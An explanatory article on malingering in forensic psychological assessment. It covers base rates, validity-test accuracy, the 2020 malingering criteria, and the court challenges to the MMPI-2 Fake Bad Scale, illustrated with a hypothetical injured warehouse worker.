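*A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* covers 1,300 people evaluated in Lexington, Kentucky, most of them for workers' compensation or a head injury. Its reported malingering rate of 24.4% is the share who failed at least three of the study's 12 validity scales. The researchers assumed everyone had an incentive to malinger because every evaluation was forensic. If 10% of genuine people failed each scale, and these errors were independent, 11% of genuine people would count as malingering. Some scales may well be more accurate than that, but their errors aren't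 independent, because six scales come from the MMPI-2-RF, three from a single memory test and two from different trials of the TOMM.

The rate in Kentucky rose with the number of diagnostic categories in a person's psychiatric history, from 21.1% for people with one to 29.1% for people with three or more. This could be because people who feign receive more diagnoses, or because people with more illness fail more scales without feigning. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

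The base rate can also vary within one practice. After adjustment for other differences, people referred by their own lawyer had about half the odds of being classified as malingering as people referred by the opposing side. Perhaps lawyers avoid sending clients they expect to do badly, or opponents request evaluations when they already have doubts.

Group averages are also easy to misread. Darzi and colleagues compared studies in which at least 40% of the examinees were women with studies in which fewer were. The studies didn't give separate rates for men and women, yet Darzi and colleagues conclude that almost half of women and about a third of men may exaggerate in these evaluations. In Kentucky, men met the criteria more often than women (26.6% versus 20.6%), though the difference was not significant after adjustment.

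### Why a failure rate is not a base rate

Some of the people who fail a test are genuine, and some distorters pass, so the share who fail can be higher or lower than the share who distort. If a test's accuracy is known, a researcher can correct for this:

base rate = (failure rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of genuine people who fail, or 100% minus the specificity.

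The correction can greatly change the predictive value. Roor and colleagues give the example of two people with epilepsy who fail a PVT with a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 90%. One wants to return to work, and the other has applied for disability benefits. For the first, they use a base rate of 10%, the pooled failure rate in studies that excluded patients with incentives, and get a predictive value of 43%. For the second, they use 16%, the failure rate in the remaining studies, and get 57%.

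But 10% of patients would fail a test with 90% specificity even if all of them were genuine. The corrected base rate is therefore zero for the first patient's group and about 10% for the second's, which lowers the predictive values to zero and 44%. A base rate of zero isn't credible either, since some of the PVTs in those studies wrongly fail far fewer than 10% of patients. Still, the example shows that a few percentage points of specificity can change the predictive values a lot.

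The problem is larger for the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS), a questionnaire with 75 true-or-false items, mostly about bizarre or uncommon symptoms. *Prevalence of Symptom Overreporting in the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS)* (Puente-López, Pina and colleagues, 2025) pooled 40 samples of patients in clinical, non-forensic settings. Of 8,844 patients, an estimated 36% scored above 16, a common cutoff for failing. The average score was 15.9, just below that cutoff.

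An earlier meta-analysis, mainly of simulation studies and forensic assessments, found specificities for the SIMS between 60% and 93%. The table shows what a 36% failure rate would imply at several specificities in that range, assuming the test catches 90% of distorters.

| Specificity of the SIMS | Patients who are distorting | Failures that come from distorters |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 35% | 87% |
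| 80% | 23% | 57% |
| 70% | 10% | 25% |
| 64% | 0% | 0% |

The same result could therefore mean that a third of patients feigned or that none did. Puente-López and colleagues criticise both researchers who count every failure as feigning and those who assume that patients in treatment must be honest and so count every failure as a test error.

Some results suggest that incentives matter. The failure rate was 21.4% in studies that excluded patients with a possible external incentive, and 54% in the US Veterans Administration's health system, where treatment can affect decisions about benefits. But failures were also common where feigning is an unlikely explanation. In one study of 89 people in treatment for a psychotic disorder, with no known incentive, 66% failed the SIMS. Only 18% failed another symptom validity test, the Inventory of Problems-29, at its standard cut score. In another study,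 77% of patients with intellectual disability failed the SIMS, perhaps because some items use double negatives and one of the five subscales resembles an intelligence test. Another subscale counts ordinary depressive complaints, which a depressed patient can truthfully report.

The correction formula can't settle what the base rate is, because its estimate is partly circular. To calculate the base rate, researchers need the test's specificity, and to measure specificity they need to know which patients are genuine. In many known-groups studies, they use other validity tests to decide, so errors in those tests can bias the base rate. A psychologist who uses that base rate to interpret a failure on a similar test may repeat the same errors.

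Until researchers have better estimates of the base rate, a psychologist can repeat the calculation with several plausible ones. The warehouse worker, who claims compensation after a mild head injury, failed one test with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. At the pooled base rate of 35%, the predictive value of that failure is 79%. At the lowest and highest rates in the studies that Darzi and colleagues reviewed, it is 59% and 93%. He is more likely than not to be distorting his self-report at any of these rates, but at the lowest, about two in five claimants who fail as he did would be genuine.

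## When does a failed test amount to malingering?

At the pooled base rate, the warehouse worker's failed test made it 79% likely that he was distorting his results. The chance that he is malingering is lower, because malingering also requires intention and a motive. To reach that conclusion, a psychologist has to establish four things:

1. His score is abnormal, meaning that few genuine patients score as he did.
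2. Illness, confusion or carelessness does not explain the score.
3. He distorted his answers or performance deliberately.
4. He did so for an external reward, here the compensation.

A failed validity test directly shows only that the score is abnormal. It helps rule out another explanation only if researchers have studied how that explanation affects scores. If people with depression seldom fail a test, depression is a poor explanation for a failure, but that finding reveals little about people who read poorly. Inconsistency scales can help rule out careless answering. Few scores provide evidence of whether a person acted deliberately, and no validity test measures what the person hoped to gain.

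Malingering is less probable than distortion because the distortion must also be deliberate and done for an external reward, such as money. Suppose 80% of claimants who distort do so deliberately, and 90% of those do it for money. If there is a 79% chance that the worker is distorting, the chance that he is malingering is 0.79 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 57%. At the lowest base rate in the earlier calculation, the chance of distortion was 59%, so the chance of malingering is only 42%. Sherman, Slick and Iverson (2020) note in *Multidimensional Malingering Criteria for Neuropsychological Assessment* that a probability of 51% satisfies the legal standard of "more likely than not". At the lowest base rate, a psychologist could therefore tell a court that the worker was probably distorting his results, but not that he was probably malingering.

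### Other reasons for failing

Severe illness can make people fail validity tests without any wish to deceive, as the high failure rates in dementia and schizophrenia suggest. Rogers mentions a case from outside the courts in which a person with dementia got none of the 50 drawings right on the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM). Someone guessing throughout would have about one chance in a quadrillion of scoring zero. This person, then, could evidently tell the old drawings from the new ones, but may have misunderstood which to choose.

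Denney left open whether unconscious motives could produce scores below chance. Sherman and colleagues hold that such scores prove deliberate deception, while the neuropsychologist Kyle Boone doubted in 2007 that they show conscious intent. Both sides cite a 1990 paper by Pankratz and Erickson, one side for the phrase "smoking gun of intent" and the other for its caution about conscious intent.

Depression, trauma, pain and fatigue are weaker explanations for failing a performance validity test (PVT). Sherman and colleagues repeat Merten and Merckelbach's argument that a complaint that barely interferes with daily life should not make someone do as badly on an easy task as a person with moderate or severe dementia. The argument works less well for symptom validity tests (SVTs), because a severely depressed patient can score high on some of them by describing their symptoms honestly.

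Some psychologists interpret over-reporting as a cry for help. In a 1996 experiment, Berry and colleagues asked volunteers to imagine that they had struggled alone for a year and could get prompt treatment only by convincing a clinic that their case was urgent. The volunteers over-reported on the MMPI-2 much as people do when told to fake illness. The scales therefore can't distinguish a desperate patient from a fraudulent claimant. But the patient in this scenario exaggerates on purpose, so this kind of cry for help is a motive for feigning rather than an alternative to it.

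People can also over-report without meaning to. *When Patients Overreport Symptoms* (Merckelbach, Dandachi-FitzGerald and colleagues, 2019) describes several ways this can happen. Earlier tests can make people more likely to say yes to later symptom questions, and misleading suggestions can increase the symptoms they report. Some personality traits have a similar effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Many Explanations for Why Patients Overreport Their Symptoms* gives the example of alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's feelings, which can lead people to mistake common experiences for serious symptoms. People with more alexithymia report more symptoms, but someone who exaggerates everything will also score high on an alexithymia questionnaire.

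Several psychiatric disorders resemble malingering more closely. In somatic symptom disorder, a person has distressing bodily symptoms and devotes excessive worry or energy to them. In conversion disorder, also called functional neurological symptom disorder, a person has neurological symptoms that no neurological disease explains. In factitious disorder, people fake or induce illness in order to be a patient.

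| Condition | Does the person deceive deliberately? | What does the person gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Somatic symptom disorder | No | Mainly psychological benefits, such as care and attention |
| Conversion disorder | No | Mainly psychological benefits |
| Factitious disorder | Yes | Mainly the role of a patient |
| Malingering | Yes | An external reward, such as money |

A high SVT score can't separate these conditions. Sherman and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Sellbom and colleagues in which people malingering bodily symptoms scored higher than patients with somatoform disorders, who scored higher than healthy people. But Sherman and colleagues know of no SVT with a validated cut score that distinguishes deliberate from unconscious exaggeration.

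Language and culture can also affect results. A claimant who reads little English may misunderstand the questions, and one who grew up expressing grief as chest pain may truthfully report many bodily complaints. Sweet and colleagues tell psychologists to adjust their thresholds where cultural, ethnic or language factors are known to affect scores.

### Feigning and real illness together

A person can malinger and also have a genuine illness. Sherman and colleagues give the example of a worker who greatly exaggerates neck and back pain after an accident but has real post-traumatic stress disorder. He might deserve compensation for the disorder but not for the pain. They also report seeing litigants with moderate to severe brain injuries who passed validity tests at first but began to fail them as their cases dragged on. These clinical anecdotes show that the pattern occurs, but not how often.

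Bosso, Vischia and colleagues (2022), in *A case report and literature review of cognitive malingering and psychopathology*, describe a man of about 60 under house arrest who did very badly on tests of memory, attention and language. He failed to count from one to ten, though his vocabulary in conversation seemed largely intact, and several brain scans had shown no damage. He also had a long history of depression, first diagnosed in 1993, the year his legal problems began. That timing is consistent with both real and feigned illness, since a prosecution can make someone depressed and can also give him a reason to appear ill.

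### The DSM-5 and the 1999 criteria

A test score alone can't settle whether someone is malingering, so psychologists have written criteria that combine it with other evidence. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook of diagnoses, defines malingering as "the intentional production of false or grossly exaggerated physical or psychological symptoms" for an external incentive, such as avoiding work or prosecution, or obtaining money or drugs. A psychologist still has to work out whether the intention and the motive are present.

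The manual's guidance for doing so is weak. Its warning signs include a legal setting, antisocial personality disorder and poor cooperation with the assessment. An uncooperative claimant whose lawyer arranged the examination would show two of these signs before describing any symptoms. Sherman and colleagues point out that the definition leaves out feigned cognitive problems, such as deliberate failure on a memory test. According to Bosso and colleagues, the criteria in the DSM-5 and its international counterpart, the ICD-10, identify only 13.6% to 20.1% of malingerers.

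Slick, Sherman and Iverson published more detailed criteria in 1999, for what they called malingered neurocognitive dysfunction. The psychologist had to consider four kinds of information:

- a substantial external incentive
- evidence from ability tests, of which the criteria listed six types
- evidence from the person's own account, of which they listed five types
- psychiatric, neurological or developmental conditions that could fully account for the behaviour

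Self-report evidence could support a finding of malingering but could not establish it alone. The psychologist chose among three levels of certainty. "Definite" malingering required clear and compelling evidence, in practice a score significantly below chance on a forced-choice test. "Probable" malingering required strongly suggestive evidence, such as failing validated tests with scores above chance. "Possible" malingering covered weaker evidence, as well as strong evidence when the results might have another cause.

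These criteria became very influential, and researchers had used them to classify 28 of the 46 groups of examinees that Darzi and colleagues reviewed. Other researchers used looser rules. The highest rate of exaggeration in the review, 67%, came from a 1999 study of 42 people that counted people as exaggerating if they met any one of six criteria, including having a paid job.

In 2011, Rogers, Bender and Johnson suggested that the Slick criteria might label too many people as malingering and argued that research had not adequately tested the criteria. Boone had also objected that psychologists could not apply the exclusion rule, because they can rarely show that an illness "fully" accounts for a result. For example, if a patient has a real memory disorder and also exaggerates, the disorder explains only some of his errors.

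### What the 2020 revision changed

Sherman, Slick and Iverson revised their criteria in 2020. A finding of malingering now requires all of the following:

- **Criterion A:** The person has a clear and substantial external incentive at the time of the examination.
- **Criterion B:** The examination produces evidence of feigning or exaggeration, either from validity tests or from a "compelling inconsistency" that the examiner observes. An example is a man who stutters throughout the interview but speaks normally to the receptionist.
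- **Criterion C:** His test results or reported symptoms differ markedly from the known course of the condition, from records, or from the account of a reliable person with little stake in the outcome.
- **Criterion D:** Another developmental, medical or psychiatric condition does not fully account for the behaviour under criterion B.

The table sets out the main changes and the reasons for them.

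| Topic | 1999 | 2020 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people feign | Cognitive problems | Cognitive, bodily or psychiatric problems, or a mixture | Many people exaggerate in more than one area |
| Result | Definite, probable or possible | Malingering or not | Few malingerers score below chance, and most researchers left out the "possible" group |
| Incentives | Mainly money, military duty and legal accountability | Also schoolwork, services and prescription drugs | The old list neglected clinics and younger people |
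| Failed PVTs | One could count | At least two, unless one score is significantly below chance | Genuine patients often fail one test out of several |
| Failed SVTs | Supporting evidence only | One can meet criterion B | The old rules missed people who distort only their reported symptoms |
| Discrepancies with outside evidence | Optional | At least one required | Test results alone had too much influence |
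| Psychosis | Ruled out malingering | Does not rule it out | People with real psychosis can also feign |

Requiring a second failed PVT and a discrepancy makes a finding of malingering harder to reach, which should protect genuine patients. Accepting a single SVT failure makes the finding easier to reach, and this change has less support. Sherman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied how many SVT failures to require. They defend the rule partly by arguing that a questionnaire samples a person's experience over time, whereas a PVT samples one moment. But they concede that one could equally treat the completed questionnaire as a single act of exaggeration.

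The exception for scores below chance depends on where psychologists set the cutoff. The 1999 criteria used a confidence interval of at least 90%, which on a 50-item test means a score of 18 or less. Binder and colleagues later recommended a one-tailed significance level of 0.20, which would raise the cutoff to 21. About 16% of people who guessed on every item would score 21 or less, compared with 3% who would score 18 or less. The 2020 criteria do not specify a level.

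A compelling inconsistency can satisfy criterion B without a test. Sherman and colleagues reasonably count a man who stutters only in front of the examiner. They also count a person who complains of catastrophic cognitive problems but drives alone to an unfamiliar place, arrives on time and speaks articulately. This second example is weaker evidence, because the person might have practised the route or had a good morning, and clinicians are poor at judging credibility unaided.

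The three psychologists describe the new criteria as a work in progress that needs testing, including in different cultures. All three receive royalties for psychological tests. Slick receives his for the Victoria Symptom Validity Test, a PVT, so he at least may gain from rules that encourage validity testing.

### Applying the criteria to the warehouse worker

Suppose the psychologist gives the warehouse worker five PVTs and he fails two, scoring 38 out of 50 on the TOMM and 6 on Reliable Digit Span. His scores on the over-reporting scales are normal. He says he remembers nothing of the three weeks after the accident, but hospital staff noted on the day of the accident that he was alert and could recount what happened.

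He meets criterion A because he is claiming compensation. He meets criterion B because he failed two tests that measure different abilities, memory and attention. By the earlier calculation, about 8% of genuine patients would fail at least two of five tests, which is below the 10% suggested in the criteria. The hospital notes satisfy criterion C. A statement from his employer that his memory is fine would not satisfy it if the employer had a stake in defeating the claim.

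For criterion D, the psychologist looks for conditions that could explain the failures. Moderate or severe dementia, an IQ below about 60, or a disorder that left the worker unable to manage basic daily activities would rule out malingering. He has none of these, so the result is "malingering of neurocognitive dysfunction". Under the 1999 criteria, his case would have been "probable" because he did not score below chance. The finding concerns only his memory and attention, so his headaches and low mood may be genuine.

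If he had failed only the TOMM, he would not have met the PVT rule. A very high score on the Response Bias Scale (RBS) might have met criterion B instead, but under the criteria psychologists are supposed to match each SVT to the kind of symptom it measures. Only nine of the 28 RBS items concern cognitive problems, and the rest concern bodily or psychiatric ones. Sherman and colleagues offer a "mixed" category for such scales, but psychologists can't tell from a high score which complaints the worker exaggerated.

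If the hospital had lost its notes, he could still meet criterion C, because severely impaired memory scores after a mild concussion count as a marked discrepancy. But if he deliberately did badly on every memory task, the same behaviour would produce both his failed TOMM and his low memory scores. Criterion C protects better when the discrepancy comes from records or a disinterested witness. Sweet and colleagues have the opposite concern, that psychologists may be unable to document a discrepancy when few records exist. This problem seems more likely with chronic pain than with mild concussion, whose usual course is well known.

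### Can several improbable findings establish intent?

The worker's results do not directly show that he acted deliberately. Larrabee and colleagues argued in 2007 that psychologists don't need a single finding that does, because they can infer intent from "the combined improbability of events" (quoted by Ben-Porath and colleagues). One failed test might be bad luck, but a genuine patient would seldom fail several, report an implausible history and contradict his medical records as well.

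The argument gives strong reason to doubt that the person is reporting and performing accurately. It gives weaker reason to rule out sincere over-reporting, because the same findings may be common in people who exaggerate without meaning to. Suppose three findings occur independently within each group, at the rates in this table.

| Group | Chance of each finding | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|
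| Patients who report accurately | 10% | 0.1% |
| People who sincerely over-report | 50% | 12.5% |
| Malingerers | 60% | 21.6% |

All three findings together are 216 times as likely in malingerers as in accurate patients, but only 1.7 times as likely as in sincere over-reporters. More findings of the same kind would help little in telling malingerers from sincere over-reporters, but a different kind could help much more. Suppose 30% of malingerers but only 1% of sincere over-reporters behave differently when they think no one is watching. Seeing this once would multiply the odds of malingering over sincere over-reporting by 30.

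The strength of the argument in practice therefore depends on how often sincere over-reporters produce each finding. Sherman and colleagues cite studies of fibromyalgia, chronic fatigue syndrome and functional neurological disorder in which relatively few patients failed PVTs unless they had a substantial incentive, such as disability benefits. If the rate in the middle row were 15% instead of 50%, the three findings would be 64 times as likely in malingerers as in sincere over-reporters. But patients who receive benefits may also be more severely ill, so incentive may not explain the whole difference. And Sweet and colleagues cite a survey in which neuropsychologists estimated high rates of invalid results among patients with somatic symptom and conversion disorders in ordinary clinics.

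Larrabee's later wording adds that there must be no "viable alternative explanation". With that condition the inference is reasonable, but the case for intent then depends largely on how thoroughly the psychologist has looked for alternatives. Several failed PVTs and a contradictory record are better evidence of intent than several high SVT scores, because sincere distress can raise those scores together.

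### How much does an incentive prove?

An incentive is arguably weak evidence of malingering, because most litigants have one and the available estimates suggest that most do not malinger. In Darzi and colleagues' pooled estimate, 35% of people with an incentive were classified as exaggerating. Ben-Porath and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which covert video showed malingering in 20% of pain patients with an incentive. Video can miss malingerers who stay indoors or keep up the act, but the study gives no reason to think that most of the other patients were malingering.

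Defenders can reply that the criteria require an incentive but don't treat it as proof of malingering. Someone who feigns without an external incentive is by definition not malingering, whatever his test results. Incentive also changes how common malingering is. Leonhard describes rates of 40% among litigants and 10% among other patients as common assumptions. At those rates, knowing that someone is a litigant raises the odds that he is malingering sixfold, from 1:9 to 4:6. Ben-Porath and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Bianchini and colleagues in which the rate of malingering after brain injury varied with the size of the incentive.

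Both points are right, but a psychologist who starts from the base rate for litigants has already accounted for the incentive. Treating the worker's claim as further evidence would count it twice. Every litigant has a claim, so having one doesn't distinguish the worker from the others, though an unusually large potential payment might.

The 2020 criteria make an incentive easier to find. Their examples include avoiding school examinations and home responsibilities, and Sherman and colleagues say that being ill almost always brings some external gain. The criteria require a "substantial" incentive but set no threshold. If psychologists apply the word loosely, nearly every patient will meet criterion A.

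An incentive can also be present without being the reason for the distortion. The worker might want the money but exaggerate mainly because he fears no one believes his headaches are real. Sweet and colleagues therefore say the psychologist must infer that the incentive is driving the behaviour. Criterion A requires only that the incentive exist, so the psychologist must base this inference on the rest of the case. The inference would be stronger if his symptoms worsened after he met a lawyer, or if they stopped him from working but not from playing sport.

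### Detecting invalid results without deciding on malingering

The AACN distinguished detecting invalid results from determining that someone is malingering in its first consensus statement in 2009, and reaffirmed the distinction in its 2021 update. Psychologists can often detect invalid results with validity tests alone, but to determine malingering they must also judge the person's intention and motive from the whole case. Sweet and colleagues call this a determination rather than a diagnosis because malingering is a behaviour, not a mental disorder.

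A person can have invalid results without meeting the criteria for malingering. Sherman and colleagues describe a litigant who, after a questionable concussion, fails one performance validity test (PVT), answers a questionnaire inconsistently, scores very low on memory tests and behaves as if he is exaggerating. They would not call him a malingerer, but would report that the concussion does not plausibly explain his scores.

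Sweet and colleagues hold that a determination of malingering may be appropriate even when someone passes every validity test, if the other evidence is strong enough. They also consider an incentive and several failed PVTs, together, strong evidence of a noncredible presentation that may be malingering, once the psychologist has ruled out a marked genuine disability. This standard is somewhat less strict than the 2020 criteria because it does not require a marked discrepancy.

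In a clinic, the psychologist often doesn't need to decide whether a patient is malingering, since invalid scores can't guide treatment whatever their cause. Whether a claimant is malingering may matter more in court, but some US jurisdictions leave that question to the judge or jury. Sweet and colleagues advise psychologists in those jurisdictions to describe results as "invalid" or "noncredible". They also say a psychologist should never conclude from a failed PVT that a claimant committed fraud, because fraud is a legal finding.

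## Why was the MMPI Symptom Validity Scale challenged in court?

Suppose the warehouse worker completes the MMPI-2 honestly. Like many injured people, he reports pain, poor sleep, fatigue and worry. These answers raise his score on the Symptom Validity Scale (FBS), one of the test's validity scales, so an honest account of a bad injury can look like exaggeration. Defence experts used the scale in injury cases under its original name, the Fake Bad Scale. Critics argued that it labelled genuine patients as fakers, and several judges excluded it from evidence.

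### From the Fake Bad Scale to the standard MMPI-2

Paul Lees-Haley, a psychologist who often testified for the defence, published the scale with two colleagues in 1991. He chose 43 items from the MMPI-2 and compared the scores of three groups. According to ABA Journal's *Test to Spot Liars Takes Center Stage in Personal Injury Cases*, malingering litigants averaged 27.6, people told to fake emotional distress averaged 25, and injured litigants averaged 15.7. Lees-Haley concluded that anyone who scored 20 or more might be lying about their symptoms.

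These averages are far apart, but none of the groups were psychiatric patients. Williams, Butcher and colleagues (2009), in *Inaccuracies About the MMPI-2 Fake Bad Scale in the Reply*, also object to how Lees-Haley chose the FBS items. He relied on his own judgement and did not check that the items distinguished malingerers from people with real bodily complaints, whereas the developers of Fp had counted how often patients endorsed each item.

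In January 2007 the scale joined the MMPI-2's standard score report. Under the accompanying guidance, a raw score above 22 should raise concerns about a person's self-report, and one above 28 should raise very significant concerns. Ben-Porath and colleagues report that the vast majority of the experts the publisher consulted had supported the addition. A plaintiffs' lawyer obtained the experts' reviews through a public records request, and the critics published extracts showing that the reviewers disagreed about the cut score. Ben-Porath and colleagues called this an invasion of the review process and declined to discuss the details, so they did not answer the point about disagreement.

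### Does the scale mistake illness for exaggeration?

James Butcher, a psychologist who had helped develop the MMPI-2, led the criticism. In *The construct validity of the Lees-Haley Fake Bad Scale* (2008), a reprint of a 2003 article, he and his colleagues examined more than 20,000 MMPI-2 records from hospitals, prisons, a pain programme and injury lawsuits. With a cutoff of 26, the scale flagged between 2.4% and 30.6% of people, depending on the setting. FBS scores correlated most strongly with scales of depression and bodily complaints, and they concluded that it measures general maladjustment rather than malingering.

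Shared items explain part of this correlation. The FBS has 13 items in common with the MMPI-2's Hypochondriasis scale and 14 with its Hysteria scale, both of which count bodily complaints. A patient with chronic pain who answers truthfully therefore raises several scores with the same answers.

Ben-Porath and colleagues reply that F, the scale the critics prefer, has the same weakness. It shares 24 of its 60 items (40%) with scales of disordered thinking, and it flagged many of the hospitalised veterans in one of Butcher's own samples. Williams and colleagues put the overlap at only 17%, but they divide the 24 items by the length of the other scales. A patient's F score depends on F's own items, so 40% is the more relevant figure. Still, people in the general population at least rarely endorse the F items, and a psychologist can check a high F score against Fp. The comparison shows that the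 critics held the FBS to a stricter standard, but it doesn't show that the FBS is safe for very ill people.

The defenders also point out that Butcher's team didn't know who in their samples was malingering, so they couldn't calculate a false-positive rate. A better test is how often patients with no known incentive to exaggerate score high, and Ben-Porath and colleagues collected such figures.

| Group | People | Scored 23 to 28 | Scored above 28 |
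|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed patients, no known incentive | 1,052 | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Chronic pain, no incentive | 118 | 23.9% | 1.5% |
| Chronic pain, financial incentive | 738 | 37.8% | 27.5% |
| Mild brain injury, no incentive | 11 | 36.4% | 0% |
| Mild brain injury, financial incentive | 135 | 32.6% | 28.9% |

Scores above 28 were rare among people without an incentive and common among those with one, which is good evidence that the scale detects more than illness. The amount of money also seems to matter. Compared with injured people who had no incentive, workers with claims under Louisiana's compensation system were about 7 times as likely to score above 29, and workers under the more generous federal system were about 13 times as likely.

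The same figures are evidence against the lower threshold. About a third of people with mild brain injuries scored from 23 to 28 whether or not they had an incentive, though only 11 people had no incentive. In a 2008 study of pain patients, 32% of malingerers and 26% of non-malingerers scored in this range, so such a score is hardly evidence of malingering. Ben-Porath and colleagues accept that moderate scores should not count as a sign of malingering in people with pain. In its guidance, the publisher had nevertheless told psychologists to be concerned about any score above 22.

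Even the higher threshold may produce more errors than the table suggests. In the defenders' unpublished sample of 476 pain patients, 14.5% of the men and 11.3% of the women they classified as not malingering scored above 28. Specificity was therefore 85% to 89%, slightly below the usual target of 90%, although the other tests may have missed some malingerers in this group.

The strongest evidence against the higher threshold comes from 2,054 women in voluntary hospital treatment for eating disorders. Williams and colleagues report that 11% scored above 28. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that some may have had disability claims, but the critics, two of whom worked at the treatment centre, say the women were not seeking disability payments. In a slightly larger sample that kept women with high F scores, 12% exceeded the FBS limit and 4% exceeded the F limit.

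The defenders' broadest reply is that none of these women would be found to be malingering, because that finding requires an incentive and other evidence. This is the correct rule for experts, but Lees-Haley had presented the scale as a way to detect malingerers, and the publisher's online guidance did not mention the need for an incentive. Williams and colleagues describe a hospital patient with bulimia who scored 29. The psychologist followed the guidance and suggested assessing her for possible malingering. Her treatment stopped for two days, and her insurer refused to pay for further hospital care but reversed its decision after a senior colleague intervened. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a score can lead to harm without a formal finding of malingering.

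### Sincere distress and the stress of a lawsuit

People can report excessive bodily symptoms without meaning to deceive, a tendency called somatization. In a 2005 study cited by Williams and colleagues, patients with chronic neck pain had very high FBS scores even though they weren't seeking compensation and passed a malingering test. A later meta-analysis wrongly counted these patients as malingerers, which made the scale look better than it was.

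Ben-Porath and colleagues answer that somatization produces moderate scores and malingering produces the highest ones. One of their samples supports this. Of 75 people whose seizures were caused by psychological factors rather than epilepsy, 40% scored from 23 to 28 but only 4% scored above 28. The neck pain study suggests that scores don't separate the two groups so clearly, and a high score can't show whether a particular person is exaggerating deliberately.

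The stress of a lawsuit may also raise scores. In earlier work, published in 1988, Lees-Haley himself had described symptoms that people credibly develop from this stress. Nichols and Gass (2015), in *The Fake Bad Scale*, found most of these symptoms on both the original FBS and its MMPI-2-RF version, FBS-r. The warehouse worker could therefore gain points because his claim is stressful. The defenders' compensation data are evidence against stress being the whole explanation, since state and federal claimants both go through a claim but score differently. But larger claims may also be more stressful, so the data don't rule it out.

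### Women's scores and moving cut scores

Women score about two points higher than men in the MMPI-2's reference group. On almost half of the 43 items, women are at least 5 percentage points more likely than men to give the answer that earns a point. Lees-Haley responded in 1992 with separate cutoffs, 24 for men and 26 for women, but the 2007 guidance returned to the same raw scores for both. As a result, Williams and colleagues note, the "very significant concerns" begin at a T score of 87 for women and 95 for men.

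A difference between men's and women's average scores makes the scale unfair only if women who are not malingering fail it more often than men who are not. Ben-Porath and colleagues report that they don't at the higher threshold. Among people with mild brain injuries who were not malingering, one man in 31 and one woman in 20 scored above 28, and in the pain sample slightly more men than women did. The pain sample included 301 men and 175 women. Because one table listed only the men and another listed all 476 people, Williams and colleagues mistakenly suspected that the results mixed two sets of patients.

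The charge of bias against women is sound for the lower threshold but has little support for the higher one. In a clinical sample that the scale's defenders cite, made up of people without incentives to exaggerate, men averaged 15.4 and women 18.2. If the scores followed a normal curve, about 19% of these women and 6% of the men would score above 22, while under 2% of the women and under 1% of the men would score above 28.

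The changing cutoffs also let experts choose which one to apply. If the warehouse worker scores 25, he fails by the 1991 cutoff and the 1992 cutoff for men, raises "concerns" under the 2007 guidance, and passes if the cutoff is 28. Ben-Porath and colleagues reply that cut scores should change as evidence accumulates, and that the recommended limits for F also rose over the decades. That is a good defence of raising the FBS cutoff, but it doesn't help a judge decide between experts who recommend different cutoffs at the same time.

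### Financial interests

Both sides earned money from the MMPI or from lawsuits. Lees-Haley made 95% of his income as an expert witness for the defence, according to Legal Newsline's *'My Bad,' say insurers, of contentious faker-finder test*. Ben-Porath was a paid consultant to the MMPI's publisher and distributor and received royalties on the MMPI-2-RF, which includes a version of the scale.

Butcher received well over $10,000 a year in royalties from a computer system that interprets the MMPI-2, and Carolyn Williams shared in them. Butcher had worked on nine cases involving the FBS since 1996, two of them unpaid, and reported testifying about equally for plaintiffs and defendants. Another critic, Carlton Gass, earned 10% to 15% of his income from private practice, and about three quarters of that practice was defence work, so criticising a scale that helps the defence went against his apparent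 interest.

### What the courts decided

American courts use two main tests for scientific evidence. Under the Frye test, a judge admits a method if the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. Under the Daubert test, which applies in federal courts and most states, the judge also considers whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, and whether its error rate is known and acceptable. A scale that experts disagree about is especially vulnerable to challenge under Frye.

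The best-known ruling came in September 2007 in *Williams v. CSX Transportation*, a Florida case decided under the Frye standard. Butcher testified for the plaintiff, while the defence had eight experts, including Ben-Porath. Judge Bergmann excluded the scale because he found it likely to produce false positives and biased against women and people with serious injuries. He also found it subjective, because experts adjusted the cut score to the circumstances. The case went to trial without the scale, and the jury found for the plaintiff.

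Ben-Porath and colleagues argue that Butcher's testimony misled the judge. He had said that 44% of women in psychiatric hospitals would count as malingering at a score of 22 or more, although nobody knew whether those women had any incentive to exaggerate their symptoms. Ben-Porath and colleagues also say his cutoff was too low for women with a psychiatric history. Their objection to the word "malingering" is fair, but the cutoff was close to the publisher's threshold for concern.

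The two sides' articles describe other cases, with these results.

| Case | State | What happened to the FBS evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Vandergracht* (2005) | Florida | Excluded |
| *Davidson* (2007) | Florida | Excluded |
| *Stith* (2008) | Florida | Excluded |
| *Anderson* (2008) | California | Excluded |
| *Limbaugh-Kirker* (2009) | Florida | Excluded |
| *Nason* (2008) | Florida | Admitted, with limits on its use to show malingering |
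| *Solomon* (2008) | Florida | Plaintiff withdrew the objection and the case settled |
| *Upchurch* (2009) | Florida | Defence stopped relying on the scale |

Ben-Porath and colleagues describe the exclusions as isolated decisions by one Florida circuit, but *Stith* and *Limbaugh-Kirker* came from two other circuits and *Anderson* from another state. The rulings were not independent, however. The judge in *Limbaugh-Kirker* had read four of the earlier decisions and found Judge Bergmann's reasoning particularly persuasive, so she could have repeated any mistake in his ruling.

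The defenders add that experts had used the scale in hundreds of cases without objection, and that by 2009 it had never failed a Daubert challenge. A lack of objection is better evidence of the lawyers' tactics than of the scale's quality. The defenders also cite *United States v. Bitton* as one example of a court admitting validity tests over a challenge, but that case concerned a defendant's competence to stand trial, and Williams and colleagues found no mention of the MMPI-2 or the FBS in the ruling.

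Some plaintiffs' lawyers prefer to let the jury hear about the scale. In a California trial, a psychologist who had called the plaintiff a malingerer admitted under cross-examination that many FBS items describe symptoms found in patients with chronic pain, poor sleep and emotional distress. The jury found for the plaintiff after three hours.

### The effect of the name

Judge Bergmann also objected to the name "Fake Bad Scale", which he called "pejorative and derogatory and thus prejudicial". By December 2007 the distributor's website listed the scale as the Symptom Validity Scale, with no notice that the name had changed. The items, scoring and initials stayed the same. Ben-Porath and colleagues say the initials link the scale to earlier research.

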